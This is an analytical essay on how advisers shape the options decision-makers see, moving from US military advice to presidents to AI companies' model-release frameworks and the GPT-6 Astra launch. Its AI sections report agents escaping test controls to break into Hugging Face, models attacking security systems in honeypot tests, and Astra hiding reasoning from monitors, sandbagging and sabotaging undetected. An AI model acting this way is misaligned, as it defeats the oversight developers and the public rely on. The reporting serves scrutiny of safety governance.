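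Bush got the policy he wanted without a public revolt, but he had spent seven months after 12 June under a strategy he thought could not work. He had also damaged trust. General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, called the behaviour of Keane and Petraeus "very unprofessional". Casey told Keane that he was advocating a policy he was not accountable for, which is a serious objection to outside advisers. Keane would not have had to carry out the surge or answer for it if it failed.

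Accounts differ on how much Keane mattered. The journalist Thomas Ricks called him the surge's "spiritual godfather", while Hadley said the White House had already settled on the idea and used Keane to give it outside support. Hadley, O'Sullivan and Feaver later praised Bush for skilfully avoiding a split, but they were judging a process they had helped to run.

*Political Generals in Irregular War* (Snyder 2010), an Army officer's study of the same decision, defends commanders who get involved in policy. Snyder argues that the aims of irregular wars are often unclear, so commanders have to help make policy to clarify those aims and get the troops they need. That is a good defence of a commander such as Casey, but it fits Petraeus less well because he did not yet command the war he was advising on.

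Violence in Iraq fell sharply during 2007, but it is hard to say how much the extra troops contributed. Sunni tribes had also turned against al-Qaeda, and the Shia leader Muqtada al-Sadr ordered his militia to stop fighting that August. Even if the surge was the right decision, Bush could have reached it by a poor method.

### Replacing one slanted menu with another

Bush got around the limits of Casey's advice by turning to people inclined to favor more troops. Petraeus expected to return to Iraq, and an officer who may have to fight a war has a strong reason to ask for as many troops as possible. His advice was still useful, and might have been more useful if he and Casey had argued their cases in front of the president. But Casey knew little about the rival plan until late in the process, so he had little chance to point out its weaknesses.

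Side-stepping also makes military support less informative. Suppose that each of five generals has an independent 20% chance of mistakenly endorsing a bad plan. A president who asks only one of them will get an endorsement 20% of the time, but if he keeps asking until somebody agrees, he will get one 67% of the time. Outsiders who see only the general who endorsed the plan can't tell how many others the president asked.

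Obama's search for a smaller force in Iraq in 2011 is similarly ambiguous. The commander there, General Lloyd Austin, first asked to keep 20,000 to 24,000 troops after that year's withdrawal deadline. Months of haggling reduced this to 16,000, with riskier alternatives of 10,000 and 8,000. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then wrote that 10,000 was the minimum. The White House turned to Mullen's deputy, General James Cartwright, and settled on about 3,500 troops, with another 1,500 rotating through. Cartwright thought he was showing Obama that a problem could have more than one right answer. Mullen considered several of his deputy's ideas "half-baked". Both may have been right. The smaller force was never deployed, because all the troops left that December.

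When a president stacks the deck, he shapes the advice he receives. Pace said approvingly that Bush ended up with his whole military team recommending "a course of action with which he was comfortable". Such agreement protects a president from criticism, but it is weak evidence that the plan is good. Officers who know what he wants may leave out their doubts, much as the staff in the pandering model recommend what they expect him to accept.

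It can also mislead the public. In 2007 Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, met Petraeus several times to encourage a modest troop withdrawal that would help preserve support for the war. Petraeus recommended a schedule close to the one Gates had been pressing for, and presented his assessment of the war to Congress in September. He told Payne that he took politics into account but based his advice on conditions on the ground. That may well be true, but people who trusted him as an independent military voice could not tell how much the White House had influenced the schedule.

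### Talking earlier and more often

Davidson and colleagues propose changing the process so that a president has less need for these manoeuvres. Before detailed planning begins, officers would give him rough options with different aims, along with rough estimates of what forces each needed, what it might achieve, and what it would cost and risk. After he responded, the planners would revise the options and then work out the most promising ones in full.

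Small standing groups would bring together the Pentagon's civilians, the Joint Staff and the regional planners, so that people who know what the president wants could talk to people who know what is possible. Officers could also answer informal questions from the White House, as long as everyone understood that the answers were provisional. A president could then turn down a bad idea before his staff had spent weeks on it.

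Rough options have their own problems. When rushed, officers give high figures, which may stay in the president's mind after better estimates arrive. Officers and civilians both worry about leaks, because the press may report a passing suggestion as the Pentagon's endorsement. Civilian departments also have few planners to send to the meetings.

Two earlier reforms had little lasting effect. In 1997 Clinton issued a directive requiring departments to plan together for complex operations. Officials drafted about two dozen plans under it, but planning for the 1999 war in Kosovo remained strictly military, and the next administration dropped the directive. In 2005 Bush put the State Department in charge of coordinating work to stabilise countries after wars, but did not give the responsible office enough money or authority. Early dialogue may still be useful, but a president who orders it also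 has to pay for the staff and make departments take part.

Frequent contact does not guarantee an honest exchange either. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Rumsfeld negotiated constantly with the commander, General Tommy Franks, and put civilian deputies on the planning staff. Together they cut a long-standing plan for 385,000 troops to 145,000, with 130,000 in reserve. Davidson and colleagues call this dialogue one-sided and dysfunctional. It had the repeated contact that the reform intends, but Rumsfeld had made clear which answer he wanted.

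### Giving each option an advocate

The political scientist Alexander George suggested a more adversarial remedy in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). Under multiple advocacy, advisers with different views argue for their options before the president, who listens much as a judge would and then decides. George thought this would work only if the president took part, there was enough time to debate, and no side had a large advantage in influence, information or analytical help. He wanted the national security adviser to act as custodian of the process, strengthening weak advocates and finding someone to argue for a neglected option.

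This goes further than inviting people who disagree. Joe Biden was free to argue for a smaller force in Afghanistan in 2009, but he had no planners to develop the idea. George's custodian would have found him planners at the start. In 2006 Hadley made sure that Bush had a surge option, but he was also steering the review towards it. George had warned that a national security adviser would find it hard to be both a fair custodian and an advocate.

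Equal analytical help is probably the hardest condition to meet. Most planners who know a region work for the commander whose plan is being challenged. An officer could damage his career by making a strong case against his own commander. The president could borrow planners from elsewhere, but they would start with less knowledge, and the extra people would increase the risk of a leak. There may be no time to do this in a crisis that lasts only days.

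The advocates might also settle their differences before they reach the president, as Johnson's advisers largely did in 1964. If they argue openly, he may believe whoever tells him what he hopes to hear. George's method would probably have helped Obama, who asked for a developed alternative and could not get one. In February 2026, it would have done much less for Trump, who had already heard the main objections to attacking Iran.

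## Should military advisers recommend, or only lay out the choices?

Alexander George wanted advisers to argue for their options in front of the president. Such advocacy is harder to accept from officers than from civilians, because a president can't easily check what officers tell him, and the public often sides with them if he rejects their advice. Scholars and officers disagree about whether an officer should recommend an option to the president, and about who may decide that an option is too bad to show him.

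### One professional recommendation

The case for a single recommendation is that an inexperienced president may not be able to tell which of two plans is reckless, however fairly his staff describe them. An officer who can tell would be failing him by keeping quiet. After the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961, John F. Kennedy's talking points for a meeting with the Joint Chiefs included a request for the military view "clear and unfiltered", according to The Strategy Bridge. It is uncertain whether he delivered them as written. They also included a request that the chiefs help fit military needs into the wider situation, so they support frank advice more than advice limited to military concerns.

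James Golby, the Army officer who wrote that article, made the main case against "best military advice" with Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official. Golby and Karlin (2018), in *Why “Best Military Advice” is Bad for the Military—and Worse for Civilians*, warned that younger officers were coming to see it as the ideal. A summary by the Niskanen Center lists five objections to the idea:

- It implies that military judgement is superior to civilian judgement.
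- It turns a recommendation into an ultimatum.
- It makes military force less useful for political ends.
- It leaves civilians with fewer options.
- It ignores the bureaucratic politics behind real decisions.

The criticism has at least reached the officers it concerns. The National Defense University put the article in a reader for Capstone, its course for new generals and admirals.

Golby had earlier proposed a humbler name, "considered military assessment", in Strategic Studies Quarterly (2015). He argued that no officer has enough combat experience on land, at sea and in the air to speak for the whole profession, and that officers often disagree. Intelligence agencies rate their confidence in a judgement as high, medium or low, whereas military advice is always labelled "best".

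General Cartwright, whose plan for 20,000 troops Admiral Mullen had tried to withhold in 2009, wrote in the same issue that planners settle on one course too early and then "attempt to make all other alternatives appear to fall short of the mark". He had lost that kind of argument himself, but he had also watched the process from near the top.

Most of these objections apply to a recommendation presented by itself. A president who also has two developed alternatives, and knows which officers disagree, can treat the recommendation as one opinion among several.

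### Options without advocacy

Golby's own framework is close to the opposite. Under it, officers judge whether a plan is feasible, what forces it needs, how long it would take, and what it would cost and risk. Elected leaders decide what the country should aim for and how much risk to accept. The two share responsibility for matters such as alliances and escalation. An officer should not say, even in private, whether a policy is in the national interest.

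Golby's framework leaves elected officials to weigh lives against political aims. It also bars officers from withholding an option because they dislike it. Golby once heard a general say that the services could cut their budgets by ten percent, but that he wouldn't tell civilians because they might do it. Under the framework, the general should have worked out the cut and explained its consequences.

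The main objection is that no set of options is neutral. An officer who thinks a plan would be disastrous may let that opinion affect his estimates, where it is harder to notice than in an open recommendation. Peter Feaver, introducing the same issue of the journal, also doubted that anyone could fix the boundary between military and political expertise in advance. New weapons and doctrines keep blurring it, and he thought civilians should decide where it lies in each case.

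In *Advisers, Not Advocates*, written during the Afghanistan review, Owens (2009) distinguished instead between advising and advocacy. He argued that military advisers must object forcefully to civilian leaders if they think a policy is flawed, and may take their concerns to Congress. Once the civilian leaders decide, advisers must carry out the policy as well as they can. Owens objected to officers who campaign for a policy, citing the leak of General McChrystal's assessment and anonymous hints that McChrystal might resign. Under this distinction, advisers can still recommend a policy.

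However, testimony to Congress can be part of a campaign. Owens seems to have become more relaxed about this. According to Feaver, by 2015 Owens thought it was unavoidable in making strategy that officers would appeal to the public and build alliances, but he considered it unacceptable for them to engage in party politics.

General Caine's reported conduct before the attack on Iran in February 2026 shows how these standards differ. At the final meeting he described the strain on weapons stocks and made no direct recommendation, which roughly fits Golby's framework. By Owens's standard, if Caine thought the attack was a mistake, he should have plainly said so to President Trump. The later dispute over whether he had softened his advice was about candour, which both standards require.

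Trump had reportedly asked everyone in the room for their view. When a president asks his top officer for an opinion, the officer should give one, because otherwise the president has to guess it. Silence also makes it easier for others to misrepresent the officer. Three days earlier, Trump had told the public that Caine expected an easy victory.

### Questioning officers about everything

Eliot Cohen, a scholar of military affairs, put more of the responsibility on civilian leaders. His book *Supreme Command* (2002) examines four wartime leaders: Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion. Cohen argued that they succeeded partly because they kept questioning their commanders about military details, a practice he called the "unequal dialogue". In *The Unequal Professional Dialogue*, Connelly (2010) explains that the conversation had to be candid, and sometimes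 offensively blunt, but that the two sides never had equal authority.

According to the Claremont Review of Books, the four leaders learned enough about war to ask uncomfortable questions, and they promoted men who disagreed with them. A Hoover Institution review describes two alternatives that Cohen rejected. In one, officers simply carry out a strategy that civilians have set, as he thought they did in Vietnam. In the other, civilians largely leave strategy to the officers.

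Under Cohen's approach, a president can accept a recommendation without being limited to it. If he asks which assumptions produced a troop estimate and what would happen if they were wrong, he may find an option that nobody had listed.

Critics questioned Cohen's evidence and how officials might use it. The Globalist objected that he had chosen four outstanding leaders and misunderstood their experiences. It also reported that Donald Rumsfeld and his deputies were apparently using the book to discredit officers who opposed bold plans for Iraq. Cohen told a Harvard audience that November, "It's not about bullying or intimidation," according to The Harvard Crimson (2002).

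That answers the charge that he was defending bullies, but it makes his theory harder to test. Rumsfeld questioned his commanders constantly before the invasion of Iraq. If his questioning doesn't count as dialogue because he had already made up his mind, we need a way to recognise real dialogue before we know how the war turns out. We also can't learn from four successful leaders how often the same habit ends badly. And a president in a crisis may have only days to learn, while Lincoln had years of war.

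### The right to be wrong

Feaver argues in *Armed Servants* that civilian leaders have a "right to be wrong". A president may reject military advice even if the officers are correct. Voters can remove a president but not a general. Experts also disagree about wars, and the Constitution gives the final decision to elected leaders. Feaver agrees, however, that officers must refuse illegal orders.

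The hardest objection is moral. James Dubik, a retired general, and Don Snider, a scholar of the military profession, argue that an officer may sometimes resign over a lawful policy he considers immoral. Dubik's example is General Harold Johnson, head of the Army during the Vietnam War, who considered resigning because he thought the president's policy was wasting lives. Golby replies that by this standard any president who sends fewer troops than his officers request wastes lives to some degree. He also cites evidence that Johnson never fully explained his doubts to the president or the secretary of defense.

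An officer who resigns without first explaining the danger, or who hides a better option, has done little to prevent the mistake. Feaver's principle protects a president's right to choose badly after hearing the alternatives, but it doesn't excuse a staff that withheld them.

### What officers think their role is

Many officers have claimed a larger role than Feaver would allow. The Triangle Institute for Security Studies, a group of universities in North Carolina, surveyed about 4,900 officers, influential civilians and members of the public. According to Kohn, the officers were surveyed in 1998–99. He and Feaver reported in *The Gap*, published in The National Interest, that a majority of elite officers thought the military should "insist", rather than merely advise or advocate in private, on matters such as rules of engagement, an exit strategy and the kinds of units to send.

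Many officers who heard the results disagreed with this interpretation, and "insist" could mean anything from arguing strongly to refusing to cooperate. But some of these officers defended insisting on their advice and resigning if civilian leaders pursued a reckless policy.

Golby reports that veterans also became more likely to think a senior officer should resign in protest over an "unwise" order, from 27% in 1999 to 59% in 2014. Veterans no longer have to obey such orders, so their answers are only indirect evidence about serving officers.

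Just Security published a survey of 221 officers at three war colleges, conducted between August 2020 and May 2021. Most were lieutenant colonels or colonels with about 20 years of service, and 74% were in the Army.

| Response | Share of officers |
|---|---|
| A senior officer can disobey a lawful but immoral or unwise order and remain loyal to a higher good | 87% |
| Would support going around the chain of command | 66% |
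| Would be likely or very likely to resign over an unnecessary war with unachievable aims | 36% |
| Would support slow-rolling an immoral order | 35% |

The question about slow-rolling described a decision that was immoral and potentially catastrophic, so these figures don't show that a third of officers would delay a troop withdrawal they disliked. In the resignation scenarios, officers were told to assume that their own assessment was probably correct. The 87% also needs care because the closest question in the published questionnaire mentions orders that officers perceive as immoral, not merely unwise, and begins with a quotation from General Milley defending "disciplined disobedience".

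Only 18% of the students at the three colleges responded, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond. The questionnaire also had no question about whether an officer may leave an option off the president's list, which would be much easier than disobeying an order.

### Who may remove a bad option?

In the week after Qassem Soleimani's killing, three former officials argued that the option should never have reached Trump. Friend, Karlin and Schulman (2020), in *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?*, wrote that experts from several departments should examine military options before the president sees them. They called throwaway options deceptive and proposed six tests, but an option that fails one of them does not always have to disappear:

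| Test from Friend and colleagues | What staff could do with an option that fails |
|---|---|
| Is it legal? | Remove it and explain the legal objection |
| Can the armed forces carry it out? | Remove it and show what is missing |
| Is it a real option, not a throwaway? | Develop it properly or leave it out |
| Does it serve the country's broader strategy? | Keep it and describe the conflict |
| Is it proportionate to the situation? | If it is legal, keep it and describe the likely escalation |
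| Does it take account of politics? | Keep it and add a forecast of the reaction |

The last three tests involve judgements that a president is entitled to make himself. If staff remove an option because it fits badly with his strategy, they may be protecting a strategy he wants to change. Karlin's position in 2020 is compatible with her complaint two years earlier that "best military advice" narrowed civilians' choices, because civilians would share the vetting. But the staff as a whole would still control which options the president sees.

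Whether to remove an option also depends on who will be choosing. Suppose planners are 90% sure that an option is bad. If they are right and include it, there is a 5% chance that the president picks it, causing a loss of 100. If they are wrong, there is a 50% chance that he picks it, for a gain of 20. Including the option therefore has an expected loss of 4.5 and an expected gain of 1, so they should leave it out. If the president would pick a bad option only 1% of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.9, which is less than the expected gain, and they should include it. Planners who filter options this way are judging the president as well as the plan, and they have not been given the authority to do that.

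Friend and colleagues write that a normal process would have recommended against killing Soleimani. Unlike removing an option, recommending against it leaves the president free to choose it. If NBC's account is right, removing this one would also have meant hiding an option that Trump himself had conditionally authorised.

### Rules for limiting the filter

Staff could tell the president which options they removed and why. In November 1964, someone would have had to explain to Lyndon Johnson why a negotiated settlement was no longer among his options. But a president could still choose one of the rejected options. One who would have chosen the Soleimani strike from a briefing slide might also have chosen it from an appendix of rejected options. The list could also leak, and it would not include ideas that nobody had thought of.

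Another rule would require officers to develop any lawful option the president requests. Golby supports this even when they think the option is unwise, provided they are candid about its drawbacks and risks. The rule would have given Obama more leverage in 2009, but it helps only a president who knows what to ask for. It would also have to say how thoroughly officers must develop an option, or they could answer with two pages, as McChrystal did when the White House asked about Joe Biden's idea. Planners can't develop everything, so Golby also wants officers to help civilians narrow the possibilities. Officers would still help filter some options out, but the president could overrule this by naming the option he wanted.

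Officers could also separate what is feasible from what is desirable, although what is feasible depends on the aim. When commanders told Obama that 20,000 troops could not achieve the mission, their answer depended on whether the mission was to defeat the Taliban or disrupt them, even though it seemed a purely military judgement. Officers who call an option unworkable should have to say which aim it would fail to achieve and what it could achieve instead. They could put this in writing before the meeting and give their recommendation after the president has discussed the options, so that he can reject their advice and still use their estimates.

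## Who writes the options when an AI model is considered for release?

A company that has trained a new AI model also has several options. It can release the model to everyone, release it only to selected users, block some of its functions, or wait. These options come with estimates of how much harm someone could do with the model, how well the safeguards work, and how often the model does things nobody authorised.

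A company's head or board may review the options its teams have written, and can order more tests, question the staff or replace them. A public official may review what the company submits, but often does so after the company has settled on one option, and seldom has the authority to stop a release in advance.

### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out in some detail who does what. It covers three AI abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each ability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold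 creates a new kind of danger, and needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.

A release then goes through five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, using a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has reached a threshold. It can ask for deeper research, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model.
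3. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each one, how well it works and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends the release, asks for more evidence about the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and suggests other conditions.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. The board may reverse it.

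The Safeguards Report deals with a "proposed deployment", so somebody has chosen a release option before the group assesses it, but the framework doesn't specify who. It also doesn't require anyone to compare a release that meets the standard with a narrower or later one that might be safer. Under the framework, the group should make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible for a company that releases models often, but it favours adjusting the proposed option over replacing it.

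The group also depends on the person it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair, the members serve renewable one-year terms, and the leadership can decide without the group. The last rule is reasonable, because a committee could otherwise block a release by never reporting. OpenAI keeps records of the reports and the group's reasoning, and employees can request a summary. A chief executive who overruled the group would therefore leave evidence inside the company, though not necessarily outside it.

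The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports from the leadership. OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024 and later described it as overseeing major model releases (OpenAI, 2025). Its members have more formal authority than the safety staff but know less about any particular model, so much of their oversight depends on what they think to ask for.

### How the three companies' rules compare

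Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the new version dropped this pledge. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Delay is still an option, but Anthropic now has more discretion over when to choose it.

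The rewritten policy requires Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models Anthropic has deployed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that also elects members of Anthropic's board, has had a larger role since late April. The Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for the reviewers it selects, which makes it harder for the company to pick a friendly one.

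The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. When a model reaches one of the framework's danger levels, Google makes it generally available only after a corporate governance body judges the safety case adequate.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (May 2026, except where marked) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
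|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests? | Staff, with outside testers if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them | Staff | Staff |
| Who writes the report? | Staff | Staff | Staff |
| Who recommends? | Safety Advisory Group | No separate committee | No separate committee |
| Who decides? | Chief executive or a person he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (rule in force until February 2026) | A corporate governance body |
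| Who can overrule or challenge the decision? | The board can reverse it | The Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report | Not specified |

At all three companies, the developer's own staff run the tests and write the report. They know the model best, and an outsider would need months to catch up. But they work for a company that earns money from releases, and interpreting their results takes a lot of judgement. OpenAI treats the abilities it draws out of a model in any single attempt as a lower bound, because users may later find better methods. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, though it thought the resulting risk was low. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out that a model had reached one threshold for automated AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

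The companies also write the thresholds and can change them. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and the last revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August. In May, OpenAI had also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice. But OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.

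The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, the same reports might still reach the Safety Advisory Group, but they would come from staff spread across other teams, whose managers may care more about a launch date.

### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

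On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the previous night, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The month before, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had escaped their controls and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident.

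OpenAI's framework required the company to halt further development if a model had Critical cyber abilities, until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, continued smaller work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated the model Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release.

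OpenAI announced both judgements together, so Astra was never officially a Critical model without adequate safeguards. OpenAI can fairly reply that it had acted on a suspicion in August without waiting for the formal rating. But it decided when to give the rating, what the safeguards had to achieve and whether they achieved it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the safeguards must cover misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model itself, but gives no measurable standard for either. A copy of the paper shows that the announcement linked to the 2025 framework, so the planned update had apparently not been released by then.

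OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but initially limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The compromise could also disrupt ordinary users' work, as OpenAI warned that its monitoring might block legitimate activity by mistake.

OpenAI's actions before and after the release show other options. It had already delayed parts of the work. In August it gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of an older model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In November it introduced a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, listed among the announcements on OpenAI's *Safety* page. So OpenAI was willing to separate cyber functions from a general release. It is unknown whether anyone proposed giving Astra only to defenders for the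 first few months.

### The estimates that came with Astra

*Path to Astra* included several encouraging comparisons between Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also ran "honeypot" tests, in which a model faced very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests that simulated the original benchmark, while Astra never tried it.

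A model that misbehaves 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 independent tests without a failure, so 100 clean tests can't rule out a 3% rate. But OpenAI chose tasks that were unusually likely to provoke misbehavior, so the rate in everyday use should be lower than in the tests. The hardest problem is that a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI relies partly on reading this reasoning to monitor the model. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

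*Path to Astra* presented the same kind of monitoring as a safeguard and did not mention that it had become less reliable. OpenAI disclosed the finding in the system card, which listed it among the most important facts about the launch. But someone who had read only *Path to Astra*, the shorter document, would have trusted the monitoring too much. Company reviewers could have had the full results before deciding, but the public got them on the day of release.

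OpenAI revised the system card on 9 September to explain how Astra's training related to the alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits. It added that the lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the correction, but it did so six days after the decision the correction might have affected.

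### Two other release decisions

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October 2026. In late September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November post on how the company checks models from training to release, discusses holding the model back.

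This is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a launch. It is weaker evidence about who writes the options, because we don't know whether the safety staff proposed shelving the model or a senior manager overruled a plan to release it with restrictions. The decision also came after the Hugging Face attack, when releasing another unreliable model would have been unusually embarrassing.

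Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. A reviewer who sees "release" and "do not release" as the only choices would miss this option. Anthropic could also have offered many other combinations of safeguards and users.

| Model | What the company chose | Other options visible from outside | What outsiders would need internal records to learn |
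|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | General release, with advanced cyber functions limited to testers | Delay, or a separate model for defenders | What the options looked like in earlier drafts, and who preferred which |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public release as planned | The October release it had planned | Whether anyone developed a restricted release, and who first objected |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Two versions with different safeguards | Each version could have appeared without the other | Which other combinations Anthropic considered, and why it dropped them |

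Companies have legitimate reasons to keep rejected options private. A detailed account of why a safeguard seemed too weak could help an attacker, and a list of postponed products would interest competitors. The lack of a published list of rejected options is therefore poor evidence that staff steered the decision.

### What OpenAI's directors were told

Boards can have trouble finding out what their company has done. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned within days, after most employees threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

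Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly tell how well those processes were working.

The journalist Keach Hagey gives a more specific example in her 2025 book *The Optimist*. According to Hagey, Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4, the company's next model. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Hagey also writes that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and that the outside directors heard about it only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

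OpenAI rejected the former directors' account. The law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the dismissal for the company, conducting dozens of interviews and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary of findings that OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security. In May, Bret Taylor, the new board's chair, cited the review and said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject.

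The two accounts are less contradictory than they sound, because directors could lose trust in a chief executive who misinformed them about safety approvals without believing that any particular product was dangerous. The complaint about ChatGPT is weaker, since OpenAI regarded ChatGPT as a modest preview built on technology it had already released. Hagey's story about the three approvals is more serious, because the directors could not have judged a release sensibly if they wrongly thought the safety panel had cleared it. OpenAI published only a summary of the law firm's review, so outsiders can't see what the review concluded about that incident.

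Toner found the discrepancy by asking for the original record. Under the 2025 framework, the board's committee can require the leadership to provide such records, but it still has to suspect that something is missing to know to ask.

### Inspectors inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the kind of access its employees have. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, whose tasks ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

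- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

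Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These are fairly good terms for a voluntary arrangement, because readers will at least know that information is missing.

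Critics compared the arrangement with what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet existed for such work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but thought the access fell short of the pledge.

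The missing Slack access matters especially for release options, because an employee who thought the company should delay a model, or offer it to fewer people, might well say so in a message long before anyone wrote a formal report. The first assessments also concentrate on training and on the use of models inside OpenAI. They may show that an estimate in a Safeguards Report is wrong, but none of the four organisations has the task of checking which release options OpenAI considered.

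### What governments can ask for

OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its own release procedure even if that procedure included only one option.

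Government testing institutes have more technical expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release, under agreements with the developers. Their researchers can contradict a company's estimates, and a bad result could persuade the company to delay. But the institutes can't forbid a release, and they depend on the company for access to the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to strengthen public institutions for this work.

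California has more legal power, though it mostly applies after the fact. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In November the state sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The court has not yet tested these allegations. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, so this one might eventually reveal more about OpenAI's decisions than any voluntary report.

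The European Commission has the broadest powers over a model already on the market. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

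Developers do not need the European Commission's approval to release a model. Those that have signed the EU's code of practice must send its AI Office a report on each model that could pose the most serious risks, explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and how they decided to proceed. The code does not specifically require them to include the release options they rejected. An official could request those, but would get them only if someone at the company had written them down.

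## What carries over from military options to AI release options?

A general who briefs a president and a product team that briefs a board both prepare options for somebody who knows much less about those options than they do. Scholars have studied the two settings separately, but no published work appears to compare them directly. The closest work, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), argues that AI companies should record who challenged a release before the decision and whether the challenge changed anything. It draws mostly on practices such as refereeing and bank supervision, and concedes that these are "principles, not proof". Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

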